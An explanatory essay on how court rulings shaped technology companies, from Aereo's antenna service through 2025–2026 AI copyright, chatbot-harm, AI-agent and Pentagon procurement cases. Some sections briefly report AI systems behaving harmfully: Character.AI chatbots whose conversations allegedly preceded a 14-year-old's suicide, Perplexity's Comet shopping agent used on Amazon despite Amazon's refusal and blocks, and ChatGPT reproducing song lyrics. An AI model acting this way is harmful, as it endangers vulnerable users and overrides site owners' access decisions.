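Aereo let people watch and record local broadcast television over the internet for about $8 to $12 a month. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a building in Brooklyn. When a subscriber chose a program, the system assigned that person one antenna, made a separate copy of the program and streamed from that copy, even if the subscriber was watching almost live. Cable companies paid broadcasters for the right to carry their signals. Aereo could have served everyone with one large antenna, but it hoped that separate antennas and copies would make each stream a private performance that needed no license.

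Broadcasters sued Aereo in March 2012, two weeks before its service opened. In July, Judge Alison Nathan refused a preliminary injunction. She found that Aereo would cause the broadcasters irreparable harm and wrote that they would probably have won but for the Cablevision decision. The Second Circuit affirmed her ruling two to one in April 2013. Judge Chin, by then a member of that court, dissented and called Aereo's system a sham.

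Aereo grew quickly while the case was on appeal. In January 2013, six months after Judge Nathan's ruling and before the appeals court had reviewed it, the company raised $38 million and announced plans for 22 more cities. It opened in Boston that May and eventually reached about a dozen cities. It raised another $34 million in January 2014, days before the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

Investors had put more than $20 million into Aereo before any judge ruled on it, so the trial ruling did not create their interest. However, an injunction would have closed the service in its only city, and few investors would then have paid for an expansion. Judge Nathan's ruling was therefore probably necessary for most of the later investment. Its influence came largely from the 2008 appeals decision, which she had to follow, so investors were relying on more than one trial judge's opinion.

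The broadcasters first responded with a threat. A week after Aereo won its appeal, a senior executive of Fox's parent company said Fox might become a subscription channel, which Aereo's antennas could not have received. Fox never made the change.

### Opposite rulings against FilmOn

FilmOn, a rival run by the businessman Alki David, offered a similar service with small antennas. In December 2012, a trial judge in Los Angeles ordered it to stop in the western states of the Ninth Circuit. He declined to follow the Cablevision decision, which did not bind him. In September 2013, a judge in Washington, D.C., reached the same conclusion and barred FilmOn everywhere except the Second Circuit, where the law favored it.

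These orders did not bind Aereo, and it announced its 22-city plan less than two weeks after the first one. But it never opened in California, which suggests that the rulings influenced where it launched. A Massachusetts trial judge refused an injunction against Aereo in October 2013, but a Utah judge granted one in February 2014, and the company had to close in Salt Lake City and Denver. For two years, the legality of nearly identical equipment depended on its location. The split also gave Aereo a reason to want a nationwide ruling, and the company supported the broadcasters' request for Supreme Court review.

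### The Supreme Court ends the service

On June 25, 2014, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Aereo, holding that it performed the programs publicly. Justice Breyer wrote that Aereo closely resembled the early cable systems that Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976, and that its separate antennas made no difference that viewers would notice.

The justices did not overrule the Cablevision decision, and they declined to decide how their reasoning applied to cloud storage. Lerner and Rafert note that observers thought the ruling restored much of the uncertainty that Cablevision's victory had removed. Two weeks after the ruling, an official of the trade group that had helped fund Lerner and Rafert's study explained in Roll Call's *After Aereo, the Cloud Comes Under Scrutiny* (2014) that cloud companies still valued the 2008 decision because it treated playback of a user's own stored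 files as a private performance. Cablevision had also paid to carry the programs its customers recorded, whereas Aereo had paid the broadcasters nothing.

Aereo suspended its service three days after the ruling. The television companies had predicted in 2008 that unlicensed services would become "entrenched" and hard to remove. But Aereo had fewer than 80,000 subscribers at the end of 2013, and unlike VCR owners, those subscribers depended on equipment the company controlled.

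Aereo then argued that if it resembled a cable company, it should qualify for the license that federal law gives cable companies to carry broadcasts. Judge Nathan rejected the argument in October 2014 and barred Aereo from streaming programs while they were still on the air. FilmOn persuaded the Los Angeles judge with the same argument in 2015 but lost on appeal in 2017.

Aereo filed for bankruptcy in November 2014, and its assets sold for less than $2 million. Its investors lost nearly all of their investment. The broadcasters claimed about $99 million from the bankrupt company and settled for $950,000. They had no injunction bond to collect on, because a bond does not cover a plaintiff who is wrongly denied an injunction.

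## Training AI on copyrighted works, 2025–2026

Cablevision stored a program only when a customer asked for it, but a company that trains an AI model copies millions of works before anyone uses the product. Congress had written no rule for that kind of copying when three trial court rulings addressed it in 2025. In one, the AI company Anthropic won on training but lost on how it had obtained its books, and within months it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

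### Which copies a developer makes

A *large language model* is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developer first needs a great deal of text to train it on. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), it then copied each book it chose for training in four main ways:

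1. It made a working copy from its central library.
2. It made a cleaned copy, without page numbers and repeated text.
3. It turned the cleaned copy into *tokens*, numbers that stand for short sequences of characters, and copied these many times during training.
4. The trained model kept a compressed copy, or so the authors argued. The judge assumed they were right.

In the third step, the software hides a word, predicts it, checks the answer and adjusts the model, then repeats this billions or trillions of times. A developer may make another kind of copy if the finished model reproduces a work in its answers. A court can therefore rule differently on obtaining a work, training on it, storing it in a model and reproducing it.

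### Ross closes before any judge rules

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal search service whose editors write *headnotes*, short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival search tool. Thomson Reuters would not license its material, so Ross trained its software partly on questions and answers that a contractor had written from the headnotes.

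Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. Ross closed in January 2021, saying that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. No judge had yet ruled on fair use, so the harm came from the lawsuit itself, as it had for the search engine Scour in 2000.

The case continued after Ross stopped offering its product. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge hearing it as a trial judge, decided in 2023 that a jury should consider fair use. He changed his mind on February 11, 2025, ruling that Ross had infringed 2,243 Westlaw headnotes and that its use was not fair, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules Legal Research Startup ROSS Infringed Westlaw's Copyrights* (2025). Ross had copied the headnotes to build a direct competitor. Judge Bibas also weighed possible harm to a market for AI training data against Ross. *In a First-of-Its-Kind Ruling, a Delaware Federal Court Rejects an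 AI Company's Fair Use Defense*, from the law firm Klehr Harrison, describes that reasoning as very useful to copyright owners in other cases.

But Judge Bibas made it easy for other developers to argue that their cases were different. Ross's tool found existing court opinions and wrote nothing new, while generative AI such as Claude and ChatGPT creates new text, images or sound. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Is Not Fair Use* quotes the judge's remark that "only non-generative AI is before me today."

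### Two judges in one courthouse

Three authors led by the novelist Andrea Bartz sued Anthropic in August 2024. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled that training on their books was fair use. He ruled that scanning printed books was also fair use, because Anthropic had bought them and destroyed each paper copy when it made the digital one. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the pirated books in Anthropic's library, which it had kept even after deciding not to train on them, and he ordered a trial over those copies.

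Two days later, his colleague Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta, the owner of Facebook, in a suit by the novelist Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate sites to train its Llama models. But in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases. He ruled for Meta because "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had almost no evidence for the right one.

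| Question | *Ross*, February 2025 | *Bartz*, June 23, 2025 | *Kadrey*, June 25, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did training serve a new purpose? | No, it built a competing search tool | Yes | Yes |
| Do lost fees for training licenses count? | Yes | No | No |
| Does competition from the model's output count? | Ross's tool competed directly with Westlaw | No, unless the output itself infringes | Yes, and it may often decide the case |
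| Can training justify pirated downloads? | Did not arise | Not for a permanent library | Yes, on this evidence |
| Who won? | Thomson Reuters | Anthropic on training, the authors on piracy | Meta |

The two June opinions differ mainly on harm to the market for books. The authors suing Anthropic said its models would produce a flood of competing works. Judge Alsup replied that people could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Judge Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy," because one person with a model can produce countless books with very little time or creativity.

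He described the harm as *market dilution*. A romance novel written by a model can take a sale from one written by a person, even without copying any of its sentences. He expected the effect to be small for Agatha Christie but serious for an unknown writer who might have become the next Agatha Christie. He added that the harm should be measured against that of a model trained without copyrighted books, which could also compete with authors, though probably less well.

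Judge Chhabria's argument fits the purpose of copyright, which is to give people a reason to create, and a court that looks only for copied sentences would miss this kind of harm. But his theory is hard to apply. An author would have to show how many sales they lost to machine-written books, and how many of those losses came from training on copyrighted works. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* never mentioned dilution in their complaint, and Meta's expert found no visible effect on their sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Even so, Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025) described the opinion as a roadmap for plaintiffs in later cases.

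The judges also disagreed about pirated downloads, partly because the facts differed. Judge Alsup treated building a library as a separate use. Judge Chhabria held that a court must consider a download in light of its final purpose, and he found no evidence that Meta had downloaded books for anything other than training. Judge Alsup also doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it deleted the file immediately after training, though his case did not require him to address that question.

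Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licenses as market harm. Counting them would have been circular, because developers owe those fees only if training is not fair use, which was the question before the court. Under their approach, a developer that buys a license out of caution, as many companies did for photocopies, does not weaken the next developer's fair use defense, though it might under Judge Bibas's approach.

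### How six books became 482,460

Anthropic had pirated six books by the three authors who sued it. At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, they could have won at most $900,000 in statutory damages. In July 2025, Judge Alsup then certified a class action covering the copyright owners of books in two of the pirated collections. The law firm Benesch reported that, by Anthropic's calculation, the company now faced up to $150,000 for each of five million books.

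That estimate was too high, because the class covered only books whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office in time. The final list had 482,460 works, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

| Award per work | Six works | 482,460 works | Five million works |
|---|---|---|---|
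| $750 | $4,500 | $362 million | $3.75 billion |
| $30,000 | $180,000 | $14.5 billion | $150 billion |
| $150,000 | $900,000 | $72.4 billion | $750 billion |

The higher awards were a real possibility because Anthropic's staff had known the collections were pirated, which would have helped the authors prove willful infringement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog." Judge Alsup had also ruled that buying a book later would not cancel liability for pirating it, although it might reduce the damages.

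Class certification therefore explains the size of Anthropic's exposure better than the fair use ruling does. Meta had downloaded one of the same pirate collections, but Judge Chhabria agreed to rule on the thirteen authors' own claims before considering a class. Meta had at least 666 copies of their books, many of them duplicates, so its maximum exposure to them was below $100 million. Anthropic had also asked for an early ruling on fair use, but Judge Alsup considered class certification at about the same time. The order of these steps may have mattered as much as the judges' disagreement about piracy.

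### Why no appeals court reviewed the fair use ruling

Anthropic sought early appeals of two rulings. It asked Judge Alsup to certify its loss on the pirated library for appeal under section 1292(b), and it asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification under Rule 23(f), which lets an appeals court review such a decision immediately. It also asked Alsup to pause the case in the meantime. IPWatchdog's *Alsup Slams Anthropic’s Request to Delay AI Copyright Trial* (2025) reports that on August 11 he denied the pause and kept the December 1 trial date.

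Anthropic argued that the size of the class would force it to settle whatever the merits of its case. Judge Alsup answered that if the company lost big, it would be because its wrongdoing was also big, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup denies Anthropic’s motion for stay* (2025). On August 12, he refused to certify his fair use decision for early appeal, according to Merchant & Gould's *District Court Refuses to Certify Fair Use Decision for Early Appellate Review*. Anthropic filed an emergency request with the Ninth Circuit the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Emergency Appeal to Delay AI Copyright Trial* (2025) reports that the company asked for a stay by September 2, before the authors' lawyers could begin notifying up to seven million people.

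The two sides agreed on terms before the end of August, less than six weeks after the class certification. The Ninth Circuit had not yet ruled on the Rule 23(f) petition, which was ready for decision. The authors could not yet appeal their loss on training because there was no final judgment, and by settling they gave up the claims they would have needed for that appeal.

The $1.5 billion settlement came to about $3,100 per listed work, roughly four times the minimum award and 2% of the maximum. The authors had reason to accept it because they might have lost at trial. Even if they had won, a verdict of many billions could have raised constitutional objections on appeal, as the judge who approved the deal noted.

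By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave the settlement final approval on July 20. Three appeals followed in August, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Two came from law firms seeking a share of the fees, and the third came from a class member who objected to the payments and to the exclusion of unregistered books. None of the appellants is asking the Ninth Circuit to decide whether training is fair use.

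Other developers can still cite Judge Alsup's ruling on training, and no higher court has reviewed it. Kinko's had kept the 1991 course pack ruling from review in much the same way. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal set no precedent for the industry. Other companies can still judge from the size of the settlement what a pirated collection may cost them.

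### The Third Circuit rules on Ross

Judge Bibas certified his ruling for an early appeal, which Judge Alsup had refused to do. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026) notes that he considered both questions, whether copyright protected the headnotes and whether the use was fair, "hard under existing precedent." Ross had no business left to protect, so unlike Anthropic, it did not need to pay a settlement to avoid a trial.

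On September 29, 2026, three judges of the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, affirmed his decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the judges' view of *merger*, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. This objection has some force because a headnote may closely follow a judge's own sentence.

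The Third Circuit's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* was the first American appeals ruling on AI training and fair use, and it came nineteen months after the trial ruling. The judges treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case," according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and stressed that it did not concern generative AI. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning still threatens generative AI companies. That may be true of a developer whose model competes directly with the works it copied, but the decision does not bind the courts in California and New York, where most of the large suits against developers are.

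### Buying books and deleting files

Anthropic began buying printed books more than a year before Judge Alsup's ruling, so the purchases did not start as an attempt to comply with it. In February 2024, the company hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project. He sent a few emails to publishers about licenses that spring, but let the conversations lapse and bought books in bulk instead. By then, Anthropic had become "not so gung ho" about pirated books for legal reasons, so fear of liability probably caused the switch to buying books.

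The ruling gave developers a procedure they could follow. They could buy a used book, scan it, destroy the paper copy, train on the scan and filter the model's answers. This is usually much cheaper than a license. In late 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 each to let a technology company train on a book for three years, while a used copy might cost a few dollars.

Anthropic also agreed in the settlement to destroy its copies from the two pirated collections covered by the class. This obligation came from a contract rather than an injunction and bound only Anthropic. Destroying the copies did not remove books from existing models. Anthropic stated that it had not used those collections to train any model it released commercially, and the judge rejected class members' requests to delete models. OpenAI had deleted its copies of a pirate library in 2022, before the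 authors' lawsuits, so deletion alone does not show that a ruling changed a company's behavior.

### Licenses, indemnities and investors

Many of the best-known licensing deals came before the rulings.

| Date | Deal | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press and OpenAI | 19 months before *Ross* |
| December 2023 | Axel Springer and OpenAI | Two weeks before *The New York Times* sued OpenAI |
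| May 2024 | News Corp and OpenAI, reportedly worth over $250 million in five years | Nine months before *Ross* |
| November 2024 | HarperCollins and a technology company | Three months before *Ross* |
| May 2025 | *The New York Times* and Amazon | After *Ross*, a month before *Bartz* |
| December 2025 | Meta and several news publishers | Five months after Meta won *Kadrey* |

Lawsuits and the risk of more may have encouraged the early deals, but no ruling on AI training could have. Developers also wanted things that fair use could not give them, such as a steady supply of new articles, which helps explain why Meta signed licenses after winning its case. Those deals were mainly for current news that Meta's chatbot could use in answers, a use that Judge Chhabria had not considered.

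Meta had earlier discussed spending up to $100 million on book licenses, but gave up in spring 2023 after finding most of the same books in a pirate library. The authors had not yet sued, and no court had said how much a company might owe for using such a library.

Indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal costs and damages, also came early. Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all offered business customers some protection against copyright claims in 2023, because customers were worried about lawsuits that had barely begun.

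Share prices reveal little about the effect of the rulings. Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies, and the thirteen authors' claims were too small to move the share price of a company as large as Meta. Funding is more informative. On September 2, 2025, a week after news of its settlement, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion. The settlement cost less than an eighth of that sum and removed a much larger risk. A start-up without such backing could not have paid it, just as Ross could not pay to defend itself.

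### New suits over how developers got their data

The clearest change after *Bartz* was that copyright owners focused more on how AI companies had obtained their works. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, such a claim could succeed even if training was fair use. In September 2025, the major record companies amended their suit against the song generator Suno to allege that it had bypassed technical protections to copy recordings from YouTube. The same month, two authors sued Apple over its alleged use of a pirated collection of books.

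Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in 2023. They said they later learned from *Bartz* about the company's pirate downloads. A judge would not let them add the issue to their existing case, so they filed another in January 2026. It covered more than 20,000 songs and sought about $3 billion, roughly the maximum award for each song. Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who had left the *Bartz* settlement also filed their own suits.

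The ruling and the settlement very probably caused much of this shift. The allegations closely follow Judge Alsup's distinction, and the publishers cited *Bartz* as the source of their information. But some copyright owners, including the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*, had complained of pirated data before his June 2025 ruling.

### Music settlements without a ruling

The record companies sued Suno and its rival Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio on October 29, 2025, and Warner settled with both Suno and Udio in November. The settling companies planned licensed services for 2026. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they made almost immediately, and Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones. Universal and Sony did not join Warner's deal with Suno.

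No judge had ruled on fair use in these cases, so the start-ups changed their products without a court order. *Bartz* may have influenced them, since they settled two to three months after Anthropic did and after the new claims about copying from YouTube. The record companies also had rights to sell, including the right to use the voices of well-known artists who consented. Investors were less frightened than Carrier's account of the years after Napster might suggest. They put $250 million into Suno that November, days before it settled with Warner, while all three major record companies were still suing it.

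### Opposite answers in London and Munich

Courts in Britain and Germany soon considered whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on, a question the American judges had left unresolved.

On November 4, 2025, the High Court in London largely rejected the photo agency Getty Images's claims against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported. The judge disagreed because the model did not store Getty's pictures. She found only limited trademark infringement, where early versions had produced images with Getty's watermark.

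A week later, a Munich trial court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models contained the lyrics, and that both this storage and the answers infringed copyright. It also rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for the answers.

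The evidence partly explains why the rulings differed. GEMA could show nearly exact copies of short, famous texts, while Getty could not show stored pictures. But the judges also defined a copy differently. The London court held that a model that had learned from a picture without storing it was not a copy. The Munich court found it enough that a user could retrieve the lyrics, even if the model held them only as numerical values. A developer that operates in both countries has good reason to stop its models from memorizing text, whichever court it thinks is right.

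Neither decision settled the law. In December 2025, the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy, and the Munich judgment could still be appealed when the court issued it.

### *The New York Times* v. OpenAI

*The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the American case most likely to test these questions together, was still pending in November 2026. The newspaper sued in December 2023, and courts later combined its case with suits by other newspapers and by authors. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York allowed the newspaper's main copyright claims to continue. Many people know the case mainly for an order to keep ChatGPT records, which did not decide whether training was lawful.

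Unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the newspaper has examples, included in its complaint, of a model reproducing long passages of its work almost word for word. In tests, Llama never produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. OpenAI has called such copying a rare bug and accused the newspaper of manipulating its model to obtain it. The newspaper also sells news to readers who might ask a chatbot instead, and Judge Chhabria had said that such models could greatly harm the market for news.

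## Early orders on chatbot records, chatbot harm and government purchasing, 2025–2026

The first order in *The New York Times*'s case that clearly changed OpenAI's conduct required the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and did not concern fair use. Judges also made early rulings in disputes over a teenager's suicide, an AI shopping agent and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

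### Deleted ChatGPT conversations

The newspaper and other publishers wanted records that might show people using ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it, so possible evidence was disappearing. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused the publishers' first request for a preservation order in January 2025. According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*, she also asked why OpenAI could not set the deleted conversations aside and anonymize them.

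On May 13, she ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate the output logs that it would otherwise delete. She refused to reconsider a few days later, as the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) recounts. The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* describes an order to preserve all ChatGPT user logs, but that overstates it. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the customers it covered:

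| Covered | Exempt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| Businesses that built products on OpenAI's models under ordinary terms | Businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stored |

OpenAI stopped erasing the covered conversations and moved them to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It did not change how it used conversations for training. OpenAI objected to the order before the trial judge, Sidney Stein, who left it in place in June. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that Altman, the company's chief executive, suggested an "AI privilege" for conversations with chatbots.

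OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, after 136 days. OpenAI then returned to its normal deletion policy but kept some conversations dated April to September because the publishers still wanted them. These probably go back to April because OpenAI had not yet erased conversations that users deleted in the 30 days before the order. The parties then disputed access to the conversations. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*, a court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers anonymized samples under a protective order.

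The court order clearly caused the change, since OpenAI opposed the policy, adopted it only under compulsion and dropped it when the duty ended. Any effect on competition is much less certain. The software developer Simon Willison predicted that business customers might switch to rivals whose deletion policies no court had overridden, but some of those customers could avoid the problem with a zero data retention agreement.

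No appeals court reviewed the order while it was in force, because it was not a final decision. The order bound only OpenAI, but much of its effect was on ChatGPT users, who were not parties to the lawsuit.

### A teenager's death and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed the company's technology.

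In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the case. She let the negligence and failure-to-warn claims proceed (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026, *AI Regulation Report*). A judge assumes at this stage that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so she had not found that the company did anything wrong.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. Judge Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. The programmers in the encryption cases had an easier argument because they had written their source code themselves.

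The ruling did not require Character Technologies to change anything, but it raised the company's expected liability, because the company now faced the cost of exchanging evidence and the risk of a jury trial. Lawyers for other families could also cite the ruling. Jamison and Chelle (2026), in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, took it as a sign that courts will examine AI systems as products that may carry duties of care.

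| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues; the company announces new protections for minors the same day |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue; the company announces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | Judge Conway lets Garcia's main claims proceed |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from Character Technologies and six other companies; Garcia testifies in the Senate |
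| October 13, 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots |
| October 29, 2025 | The company says it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 |
| January 2026 | The company and Google agree to settle with Garcia and several other families |

The first two sets of protections came before the ruling, so it cannot have caused them. They followed the filing of lawsuits and the accompanying publicity.

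The ban on open-ended chats was a much larger step. It came five months after the ruling but less than seven weeks after the Federal Trade Commission's demand. In its announcement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It had a reason not to mention the lawsuits, since linking the ban to Setzer's death could have helped the plaintiffs. The new California law does not fully explain the ban, because it did not bar minors from chatting. It required companies to remind minors to take breaks and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. A Senate bill introduced the day before the announcement would have barred minors from chatting.

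As a rough comparison, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of another teenager sued it and before any judge had ruled on their claims. Publicity and the threat of regulation therefore seem to explain the limits on minors better than Judge Conway's decision does, though her decision made the lawsuits harder to ignore.

Her ruling probably had more influence on the settlement, because it strengthened the families' bargaining position. Chelle and Ahmad report that the settlement was still not final in April 2026 and that the court had extended the deadline for dismissing the case. A settlement would also leave the speech question unanswered by an appeals court.

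### An AI agent that shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. The browser runs on the user's computer. When someone asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the browser communicates with Amazon.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Perplexity declined to label the assistant with text that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. Amazon tried other technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. When those failed, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

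On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, although she thought the question was close. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter the protected parts of Amazon's systems, such as customers' accounts. Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way and certify that it had complied. Chesney refused to pause the order during the appeal, but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to do so.

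Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction on March 16, the day before it would have taken effect. CyberScoop described the pause as temporary while the judges considered a longer stay. The injunction was still on hold in early April, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). The appeals court vacated it on August 4.

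The appeals judges concluded that Comet's users, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. They called the assistant a tool, "not a person for statutory purposes," however advanced it was. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. McCarthy (2026), who had called Judge Chesney's ruling a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to AI agents, welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In a comment included in the article, Goldman compared the case with Cablevision's, in which the court also had to decide whether the company or its customer had acted.

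The injunction did not force Perplexity to change anything because it was stayed in time. Even a few days' delay could have mattered, since a company cannot recover destroyed data by winning an appeal. Amazon's refusal, its technical blocks and Perplexity's decision not to label the assistant all came before any ruling. The companies were fighting over who would control a customer's shopping, and each acted in its own commercial interest before going to court.

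The appeal decision may influence other developers more than the injunction did. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises developers to avoid connecting their own servers directly to the websites their agents visit. Developers who follow this advice would be designing their products around a ruling, as Aereo did with the Cablevision decision, and the approach has similar limits. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on the hacking laws and only on how Comet worked with Amazon. It left open other claims against Perplexity and noted that Amazon could still restrict its customers through its terms of service. The case went back to Judge Chesney.

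### The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic refused on February 26.

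The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March, he formally designated it a *supply-chain risk* under two laws. The label lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. Anthropic (2026) noted in a court brief that it had to challenge each designation in a different court. Challenges under one of the laws go straight to an appeals court, so no trial judge ruled on that designation.

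| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Enjoined, March 26, 2026 | Left in force, April 8, 2026 |
| Main ruling | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Agencies obeyed the President within hours, before any court had ruled. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government's personnel office blocked Claude that day and the Treasury removed it within about a week. In the same period, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Much of the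 evidence about customers came from Anthropic's own staff, but the government did not dispute it.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. The public reacted differently from the contractors, with more than a million people a day signing up for Claude in the first week of March by Anthropic's count, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

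In a March injunction, Judge Rita Lin barred the agencies in the case from carrying out the President's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other agencies, restored Anthropic's products on April 3. GSA said it did so because of the injunction, which is unusually direct evidence that a court order compelled the change. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

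The Pentagon's conduct changed much less. After the injunction, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department's ban still stood (Breaking Defense, 2026). Judge Lin had expressly allowed the department to move to other suppliers by lawful means, and her order did not cover the second designation, made under section 4713. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war.

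In March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's software within 180 days. A July report by Breaking Defense (2026) describes a second memo, dated April 2, that was almost identical but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. It also restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. The timing suggests that officials rewrote the memo to fit the injunction while keeping the policy. Michael later said that the department had removed more than 90% of the software, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*.

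Some officials wanted Anthropic's technology anyway. Judge Lin cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. So the product's usefulness, as well as the injunction, helped keep Anthropic's technology in government use.

Before Judge Lin ruled, the government's lawyers told her that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They also said the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude as a general tool to write software for the military. Hegseth's announcement had barred both uses. The lawsuit had thus narrowed the policy before the judge issued any order, although a contractor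 that depended on the Pentagon still had good reason to avoid Claude.

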